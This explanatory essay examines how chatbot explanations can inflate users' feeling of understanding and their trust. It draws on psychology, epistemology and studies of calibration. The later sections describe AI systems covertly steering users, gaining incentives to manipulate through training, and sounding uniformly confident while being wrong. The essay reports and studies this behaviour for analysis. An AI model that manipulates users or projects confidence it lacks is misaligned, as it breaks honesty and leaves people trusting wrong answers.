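# How conversational AI can give people a false sense of understanding

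## The feeling of understanding and why people depend on others for knowledge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in conversational prose. People use them to look up facts, get advice and have things explained. Reading a clear explanation usually gives people a feeling of understanding, the sense that they grasp why or how something is so. They can have this feeling whether or not they do grasp it. Psychologists and philosophers studied the gap between feeling that one understands and actually understanding for decades before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to chatbots comes from that work.

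An explanation can feel clear even when it is wrong. Suppose a passenger waiting for a flight asks a chatbot why aeroplanes stay up. The chatbot replies that a wing is curved on top, so air passing over it has further to travel than air passing underneath. It says both streams must reach the back edge at the same moment, so the upper one moves faster. Faster air has lower pressure (Bernoulli's principle), and the difference in pressure lifts the wing. The passenger finds this explanation clear and satisfying. But the two streams don't have to arrive together, and on a real wing the upper air reaches the back edge first.

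The passenger is right that air moves faster over the top of a wing and that the pressure there is lower. But the passenger can't explain how a stunt plane flies upside down or why a paper dart with flat wings glides, because the explanation they have accepted implies that neither should work. Philosophers often identify understanding with what people can do, and *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes accounts in which it consists of abilities such as answering questions and making predictions. By that standard, the passenger has some true beliefs and a feeling of understanding, but does not understand how wings keep a plane in the air.

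Even a great scientist can get the right answer without understanding why it is right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the answer correctly, but his verbal explanation of why it was correct was wrong, and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different dice problems. The paper also lists an illusion that closely fits the passenger, in which a person who receives an explanation believes that whoever gave it understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete.

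### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known experimental work on the subject concerns the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People tend to overrate how well they could explain a mechanism unaided until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes a version whose instructions show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like for a crossbow. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They answered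 a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

The ratings fell, and they fell further for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers later used the means and spreads from two of the original studies to calculate an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions in psychology. Later work has found the same pattern in children and experts, and when people rate their understanding of the consequences of policy proposals. The method measures a change in people's opinion of their own understanding, but it does not by itself show how good their explanations were.

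People can overestimate their understanding of a mechanism more easily than their knowledge of a fact. People who cannot name the capital of Mongolia find that out as soon as they try. People who use zippers every day know what a zipper is for, what it looks like, and roughly what kind of thing makes it close. On the traditional account, they mistake this outline for detailed knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does, and points out that the English question "How does this work?" can refer to either.

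Neither account covers everything. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday ones, and that people overrate their knowledge of a topic when they think others in their community understand it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Trying to explain a zipper, for example, seems to lower an inflated estimate of one's knowledge in general, as well as showing how little one knows about zippers. The causes remain unsettled. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to know about, but when they tested 255 students on events in national history, neither this social pressure nor a distracting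 memory task had a direct effect.

The illusion may also be useful. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that it keeps people from searching endlessly for deeper explanations. Most people need a zipper to close, but they can leave understanding how it works to the people who make zippers.

### What the feeling is worth as evidence

If people stop looking for an explanation when they feel they understand, it matters whether that feeling comes at the right moment. The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that it often does not. He holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although scientists and laypeople alike treat it as a sign of one. The physician Galen must have felt it when he traced melancholy to black bile, and Ptolemy wrote with complete assurance that the earth lies at the centre of the universe.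 Darwin felt it too, about natural selection, so the feeling does sometimes accompany a correct theory. But Trout denies that a person can use the feeling to tell whether a theory is correct.

Trout traces the feeling largely to two biases. One is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. Three to six months later, 84% of them remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened, or lower odds to events they believed had not. Explanations always come after the event, so they are open to the same distortion, and once someone has settled on one, no other seems possible.

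The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people which cause of death was the most frequent in the United States, from a set of causes, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 (99% certainty), they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right between 85% and 90% of the time.

These figures come from factual questions, and Trout says only that there is no reason to expect people to do better on "why" questions. That is a gap in the argument, but Rozenblit and Keil's results, published the same year, suggest that people assess their own knowledge less accurately when the subject is how something works. The philosopher Henk de Regt objected that Trout treats understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* rejects this as a misreading,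 with some justification, because Trout criticizes the feeling of understanding and can still accept that actual understanding matters.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure how well confidence tracks the truth in two ways. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

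Suppose Anna gets ten answers from a chatbot, six of them right, and is 85% confident in each. The answers are 60% accurate, so she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. She also shows no discrimination between right and wrong answers, because she is equally confident in all ten. Two other people, Boris and Clara, get the same ten answers.

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Excess over 60% accuracy | Difference between right and wrong |
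|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85% | 85% | 85% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Boris | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Clara | 95% | 70% | 85% | 25 points | 25 points |

Boris is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which answers to check. Clara is as overconfident as Anna on average, but she would catch every error by checking the four answers she is least sure of. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might make Anna as well calibrated as Boris, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check. To become more like Clara, she would need some sign that differs between the good answers and the bad ones.

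Feedback can improve calibration. Trout cites an experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues removed people's overconfidence by giving them specially prepared feedback on a strict schedule. Everyday explanations get no such feedback. No one checks a passenger's explanation of how a plane's wing works, and the plane flies whether or not the explanation is right, so the passenger has no occasion to discover a mistake.

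Reading can also raise confidence. In three experiments, *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) found that people who read an introduction to natural selection became more confident that they understood it than people who read something unrelated. Greater confidence is reasonable if knowledge also increases, so a study that measures only confidence cannot show that anyone has been misled.

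### Knowledge that is easy to reach

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments with search engines to test what happens when outside information is always at hand. As Fisher describes them, half the participants looked up the answers to questions such as why the moon has phases or how a zipper works, while the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful.

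Neither group had read anything about the unrelated topics, so the searchers' higher ratings cannot be due to something they had just learned. Fisher interprets this as people mistaking information they can look up for information they know. Alternatively, searching may raise confidence in general, much as struggling with one explanation lowers it in Meyers and colleagues' experiment.

Later studies of this finding have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced it across four experiments, in which people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who only read the same explanations. Bittner and Storm (2021), in a conference poster titled *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive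 evidence that searching changes people's judgments of what they know. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo's *Information without knowledge* is more telling than either because it compared confidence with performance. Participants prepared for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

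These results may not apply directly to chatbots, because a chatbot user types a question, as the searchers did, but receives a finished answer, as the comparison groups did. The experiments don't show which of the two matters more when they are combined.

### Why people rely on others anyway

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that people would have worse beliefs if they trusted only what they had worked out for themselves. Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or source for a belief, without having the evidence oneself. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opens with a list of such beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. Hardwig could have gathered the evidence for any one of them, but no one has the time or the talent to do it for all.

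In Hardwig's argument, person A has evidence for a claim. Person B does not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are about A, such as A's training or the inquiry A has carried out, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational, even if B could not follow A's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which would be absurd.

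Hardwig goes further and says that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who tried to do so about everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Experts must also rely on other people for knowledge outside their specialty, and often within it. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports 47 rare particle events that the team found in more than two million pictures. No single person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

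Other philosophers have qualified the argument without rejecting it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts the dependence but argues that a person who relies on an expert does have evidence. It seems natural to count a cardiologist's opinion as some evidence about a heart. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends independent thinking as the right ideal for experts, whatever laypeople should do.

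Hardwig also recognized that depending on experts can fail. Laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, and asking a second expert about the first means relying on another expert. They may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. Such bias matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments and will detect it.

Hardwig's layperson, though, knows that someone else has the evidence. A passenger who thinks "the chatbot is usually right about physics, so this is probably true" knows this too. One who thinks "now I see how wings work" depends on the chatbot just as heavily without noticing it, and has less reason to go back and ask. Much ordinary knowledge works well enough even when people don't notice where their own understanding ends and other people's begins, as long as those other people do understand. Keil, in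 *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), describes lay explanations as coarse and overrated but still workable, because people can draw on the understanding of others.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

In Hardwig's formula, B needs good reasons to believe that A has carried out the relevant inquiry, and it is not obvious how this applies to a chatbot. A chatbot is built around a large language model, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers developers set by training. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic process. During training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from what precedes it. To write an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Given "The first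 person to walk on the Moon was", it produces "Neil Armstrong" because its training text makes that continuation very likely. A model trained only on astrology would produce plausible astrology. After this initial training, developers adjust the model further, in part by preference training, which favours answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Many chatbots can also search the web or write out intermediate steps before they answer.

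Floridi and colleagues conclude that such models do not really reason. Other researchers think the models build an internal picture of the world and can draw inferences within it. On either view, a chatbot can be right very often, and people can measure how reliable it is on a given subject. But a user reading a single answer does not have that measurement. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites research on algorithmic advice which found that people who cannot observe the advice's quality judge it by surface features, including fluent language and a confident tone, both present in the false account of the wing.

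## When trust is warranted and when it is engineered

People who judge a chatbot's answers by their fluency will tend to trust wrong answers as well as right ones. This may do them little harm if the chatbot is usually right, but it still matters why they trust it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust in an AI model warranted when it results from the model's trustworthiness. Trust with any other cause is unwarranted, even if the model never fails.

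### Trust that reliability causes

On this account, people trust a model when they believe it will keep to a "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever they count on the model to do, such as answering correctly or keeping their data private. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. People can trust a system in one respect and distrust it in another. Robert Hoffman, whom the paper quotes, was sure his word processor would handle simple documents well and equally sure it would crash on long ones.

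The paper's example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets often build both good interfaces and accurate models, so the two tend to go together. But the interface doesn't make the model accurate, and the user would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. Engineered trust is unwarranted in the same way, because it comes from features such as fluency, warmth or agreement, which would increase trust just as much if the source were unreliable. This can happen even if nobody added those features to mislead users.

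Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. In one, which they call intrinsic, a person understands how the model actually reaches its decisions and recognizes this as a good way to reach them. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't have to follow the studies, but has to know that they are respectable and support what the doctor says. A simple model isn't enough for this kind of trust, because a layperson may be able to follow every step of a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a verdict) without knowing whether those are the right questions to ask.

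Chatbot users will find it hard to judge an answer by how it was produced, because the chatbot's explanation is more text from the same model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, may be a justification after the fact. A user who finds every step sensible may still know nothing about the process that produced the answer.

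Trust is extrinsic when it is based on how the model behaves, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. People can get this evidence from an expert who has examined the model, from the model's record in use, or from a set of test questions with known answers. The strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues require an evaluation that only a model able to keep the contract could pass. A chatbot's high score on school examinations, for instance, is weak evidence that it will answer questions on tax law correctly.

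A model's overall accuracy is also less informative than it looks. In another of the paper's examples, a model is right in half of all cases, no better than a coin toss. Users then learn from an explanation that it is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another. The model is no more accurate, but its users can now tell when to trust it, as Clara could in the earlier example.

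### Changing the reliability

Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's trust in a model is warranted, since asking people how much they trust it can't show this. Researchers measure people's trust, change the model's reliability by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of the original trust was warranted.

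In a hypothetical example, two assistants, Alder and Birch, write equally well, but Alder's answers are right 90% of the time and Birch's 60%. Some people judge the assistants by their style and expect both to be right 85% of the time. Others check a sample of each assistant's answers against a reliable source.

| Users | Trust in Alder (90% right) | Error | Trust in Birch (60% right) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
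| Judge by style | 85% | 5 points too low | 85% | 25 points too high |
| Judge by checking | 85% | 5 points too low | 62% | 2 points too high |

A researcher who studied only Alder would find both groups equally well calibrated, and might conclude that both had good judgment. The difference appears if Alder's developer replaces it with a cheaper version that writes in the same style but is right only 60% of the time, a drop of 30 points. Trust falls by 23 points among the people who check, and doesn't fall at all among the people who go by style. Their trust in the original Alder was close to its actual accuracy only because its style happened to produce that level of trust.

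Checking ten answers from each assistant is usually enough to tell them apart. The chance of finding at least three errors is about 83% for Birch and about 7% for Alder. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the person checking can recognize them, which many users can't do on the subjects they ask about.

The test resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a true belief counts as knowledge when it tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Someone who reads 21°C from a thermometer stuck at 21 has a true belief if the room happens to be at 21°C, but would have the same belief in a freezing room. Similarly, the people who judge Alder by its style correctly believe that it is reliable, but they would believe this even if it were not.

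Nozick had to refine the condition because of cases like this one. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it either way. Yet she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore held the person's method fixed and asked what she would have believed by looking at him if he had been ill. The reliability test should also hold the method fixed. Someone who has checked Alder's answers might have trusted it for its style if they had not checked, but that does not count against the trust they now have, which rests on the checks.

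*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, had affected their trust. 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The people who reported no change may have had engineered trust, or they may have expected errors all along and had no reason to revise their view. One participant described trusting ChatGPT fully when a mistake wouldn't matter and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be right. These are self-reports, and the survey didn't vary the model's accuracy, so an experiment that does would test more directly how trust responds to errors.

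References can create unwarranted trust, and checking them can correct it. Ryser and colleagues summarize research in which people trusted a model's output more when it contained references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Their trust typically fell when someone checked the references and found them inaccurate.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an explanation for why people don't check more often. People have limited time and attention and can't get to the bottom of most questions, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often use their feelings for this, taking confusion as a signal to keep going and a feeling of clarity, Nguyen's term for the feeling of understanding, as a signal that they can stop.

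If so, anyone who can produce the feeling can end a person's inquiry before they find what is wrong with the idea. Nguyen describes two experiences that a manipulator would want to imitate. One is the moment when scattered facts seem to fit together. The other is how easily the person can sort new cases, explain new events and pass the explanation on from then on. A conspiracy theory offers both, since a believer can use the plot to explain almost anything, including critics' objections. The theory can have flaws as long as it feels clear before anyone reaches them. Its inventor also has an advantage over honest inquirers, who have to fit their explanations to the facts.

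In Nguyen's other main case, nobody intends to mislead. Universities and governments summarize complicated things as scores because they have large organizations to run. At a university where Nguyen once worked, lecturers entered students' test results and saw them feed into the department's and the university's "learning outcomes". This gave them a strong sense of understanding how everything connected, whether or not the scores measured what students had learned. People who spoke in these terms also seemed more expert, because outsiders take clear communication as a sign of expertise. Nguyen calls such surroundings hostile environments and compares them to the deep sea, which is dangerous to people without being designed to harm them.

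Trusting a feeling of clarity can still be sensible. Nguyen cites work by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that accepting statements that are easy to process is a good rule when true statements outnumber false ones. In *The Eureka Heuristic*, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue that moments of insight help people choose the right solution to a problem. The feeling can therefore be informative, but a simple calculation shows how it can stop being so.

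Suppose a reader sees 100 explanations, of which 70 are correct. Correct explanations feel clear to the reader 70% of the time, and wrong ones 30% of the time. Then 58 explanations feel clear, and 49 of those (84%) are correct. Half of the other 42 are wrong, so the reader would catch 21 of the 30 errors by checking only the explanations that feel unclear. Now suppose a skilled writer makes all 100 feel clear without correcting any of them. Only 70% of the clear explanations are now correct, so a reader who still expects 84% is overconfident by 14 points. Worse, no explanation stands out as needing a check, so the reader catches none of the errors.

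Nguyen recommends that people learn to be suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as they have learned to be wary of food engineered to be delicious. This would help against a conspiracy theory that is unusually neat compared with its rivals, but it would help less with an assistant whose answers are all clear, because the suspicion would apply equally to every answer, as a general warning does.

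Nguyen was writing about politics and bureaucracy, and presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a related claim about chatbots in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A search engine lists documents, and people have to judge which to believe. A chatbot searches, selects and explains in a single response, so the user can skip the judging. They call the result "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having done the work of evaluating it. This can happen even when a chatbot is very accurate, because its users may never have to evaluate what it tells them.

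### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

If a chatbot's style leads people to trust it more than they should, whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, particularly on whether it requires someone to intend it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion offers people reasons they can examine, while coercion removes their acceptable options. People usually know when either is happening, but they typically discover manipulation only afterwards, if at all, and then feel played. Deception is one form of manipulation. Flattery, guilt and the framing of a choice can also manipulate people, as long as they don't notice the influence.

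On this definition, a system without intentions can't manipulate people, although a company can use one to do so. If the company never meant its chatbot's confident tone to influence anyone, no one has manipulated the user. Researchers still apply the definition to AI, sometimes without requiring a human intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. Susser and colleagues hold that hidden influence threatens people's autonomy, their ability to act for reasons they recognize as their own. A reply in the same journal, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that empirical testing is needed to show that manipulative technology has this effect.

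The philosopher Michael Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is going on. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when it is careless, meaning that the manipulator wants to have an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reasons. Klenk later changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. One of Klenk's examples is people who share fake news to show that they belong to a group. They choose the story because it signals membership, regardless of whether it gives readers a good reason to believe anything.

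Software can meet this condition. Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because they influence users without any intention of revealing users' reasons to them. The later version of the account is based on why a means of influence came to be there, so it excludes cases like a thunderstorm, which drives people indoors without any intention of revealing reasons. If confident answers get higher ratings than hesitant ones during a chatbot's preference training, the chatbot will write confidently because people like confidence, whether or not it helps them judge the evidence. On Klenk's view, the chatbot's tone could count as manipulative even though neither the developer nor the chatbot set out to mislead.

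In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyse four features that a definition of manipulation might include, and ask how researchers could measure each one in an AI system. They don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change people's behaviour or states of mind if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a causal diagram, with one point for the system's action and others for the user's state and the reward. The incentive exists if a path runs from the action through the user's state to the reward. For example, a system that recommends posts might get more clicks later by making a user's tastes more predictable now. A system with such an incentive may still never learn to act on it.

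Carroll and colleagues define intent without reference to a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. The method is similar to the reliability test of Jacovi and colleagues, who instead change the model and observe the user's trust. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but a definition that left it out would also count harmful behaviour that a system produced once, by accident, while trying out actions at random.

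Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine, but few know how its developer trained it, and it is unclear how much of this ignorance should count as covertness. Harm is also hard to assess. One approach compares people with how they would have been without the system, but someone has to decide what "without the system" means and which changes are bad. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. Manipulation also does not require falsehood. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by truthfully telling them about recent crashes.

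On their analysis, a system without human-like intentions could manipulate people, because it could have an incentive to influence them and act on it systematically without their awareness. Nguyen reaches a similar view through the philosopher A. W. Eaton's work on what artefacts are for. If a feature appears by accident but people keep reproducing it because of its effect, that effect becomes part of its function. So if developers kept a chatbot's clear, confident style because users were satisfied and asked no more questions, ending inquiry might become part of that style's function.

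These disagreements matter for deciding whom to blame, and legislators who define manipulation have to take a position on intent. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. But we can determine whether a user's trust is warranted without settling these disagreements. The reliability test depends only on what causes the trust, so its result is the same whether or not anyone intended to create that trust.

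### The doctor's manner

Presentation affects all trust, so the distinction between warranted and engineered trust may seem too sharp. Patients respond to a doctor's calm voice as well as to the diagnosis. If any influence of manner made trust unwarranted, almost no patient's trust in a doctor would be warranted.

It helps to treat warrant as a matter of degree. Read literally, the definition in Jacovi and colleagues is too generous, because it counts trust as warranted if a change in reliability would alter it at all. Their test is more useful because it measures how much trust changes. If Alder's accuracy fell by 30 points and someone's trust fell by 10, only part of that trust would depend on Alder's accuracy. Most patients' trust in their doctors would also depend only partly on the doctors' accuracy.

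Manner can also be informative. A good doctor sounds surer about a broken wrist than about an unexplained fever, and a patient who notices this learns when to ask for a second opinion. Nguyen notes that people often find a subject easy to think about because they have a lot of experience with it, which tends to make them more accurate. Manner becomes misleading when it stays the same while accuracy varies. Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which language models were often overconfident and inaccurate about their own knowledge. If a chatbot sounded less sure when it was wrong than when it was right, its users would have the sign that Clara had, and their response to its tone would be partly warranted.

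### Deferring to a source that one cannot check

The other objection is that people are sometimes right to defer to a source they cannot check. Hardwig made this argument about human experts, and it applies to any source more accurate than the person consulting it.

Suppose Dana answers yes-or-no questions on some subject correctly 70% of the time, and the chatbot Alder is right 90% of the time. She would do better to adopt all of Alder's answers, even those that contradict hers. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 34 questions in 100, and Alder will be right on about 27 of those. Overruling Alder would help only if she could tell which seven or so it had wrong. The chatbot Birch is right 60% of the time. Dana would disagree with it on about 46 questions in 100 and be right on about 28 of those, so she should usually keep her own answer.

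Dana should therefore defer to Alder but not to Birch. If she goes by style, she will defer to both, gaining 20 points of accuracy with Alder and losing 10 with Birch. The objection is correct that she doesn't have to check each answer, but she needs some way of telling which assistant she is dealing with.

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman warned that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He trusted track records more, because a layperson can sometimes verify a prediction, such as the date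 of an eclipse, without understanding how the expert made it.

Some of this also applies to chatbots. Dana can look up how an assistant did on independent tests and find out whether its developer profits from the advice it gives. She can also ask several assistants, but Goldman pointed out that agreement adds little when one expert repeats another, and assistants trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. Marchal and colleagues similarly warn that relying on systems with overlapping training data could make a society's knowledge more uniform.

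If Dana relies on test results, her trust can be warranted even though she checks nothing herself. Her trust would fall if Alder got worse, provided that the testers noticed and published the decline and Dana heard about it. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the testers may use questions unlike hers, or the developer may update the assistant after the test.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, set out requirements for a trustworthy AI source. They write about AI agents that look for, assess and spread information with little supervision, but most of the requirements would also suit a chatbot. The source should be demonstrably competent in the subject, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. Its claims should be falsifiable, so it should be able to give others what they need to test them, including its evidence,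 the tools it used, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. It should also behave as an honest inquirer would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views when the evidence changes. They define these virtues by behaviour, so the system doesn't need to have beliefs or intentions.

An assistant could satisfy all three conditions and still receive unwarranted trust if people trusted it for its charm. Marchal and colleagues partly address this problem by adding that AI systems would need equivalents of the institutional checks on human experts, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They suggest publicly agreed limits on error before systems act on their own in fields such as medicine and law, and public records of major updates and of outputs found to be false. These measures could lower trust in a system when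 it became less reliable, even among people who can't assess its answers.

Proposals to give users alternative views, evidence and explanations conflict with other things users want. A user with a quick question may find a list of alternative views pedantic. A full account of the evidence takes time to read, and some people will ignore it. Others may trust the system more because it has given an explanation, even a bad one.

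## Chatbot explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which often carries some information about whether the answer is right. Users don't normally see these probabilities and have to judge from the text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. They compared how well a model's own probabilities tracked its accuracy with how well people could judge that accuracy from its explanations.

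### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The three models in the study are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered short-answer trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

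In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most knew little about the topics, so they had to rely on the explanation.

The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the judgments into bins by confidence, such as all those between 80% and 90%. In each bin they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then averaged these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

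ECE = Σ (judgments in bin ÷ all judgments) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

ECE and AUC can rank people differently. In the earlier example, Anna's ECE is 0.25 and Boris's is 0, but both have an AUC of 0.5 if ties count as half. Clara has a perfect AUC of 1, but her ECE of 0.31 is the worst of the three because she is 70% confident in four answers that are all wrong.

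The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. Both gaps appeared with all three models. The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

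The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had learned from everyday use to expect 80% accuracy would have been overconfident here. This can't explain the low AUC, though, because AUC depends only on which answers people trusted more, not on how confident they were overall.

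### Longer explanations and more honest wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and follow this with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

People trusted the answers less when the model's wording was less certain. They trusted the answers more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

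Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They reanalyzed the judgments they had already collected, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Both gaps narrowed in this subset, so people can use expressions of doubt that match the model's confidence. The result would be more convincing if the model's wording had matched its confidence from the start.

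Judging the model's accuracy better did not help participants answer more accurately. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. With matched wording, they had a better idea of which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them, though outside an experiment they could have looked those answers up.

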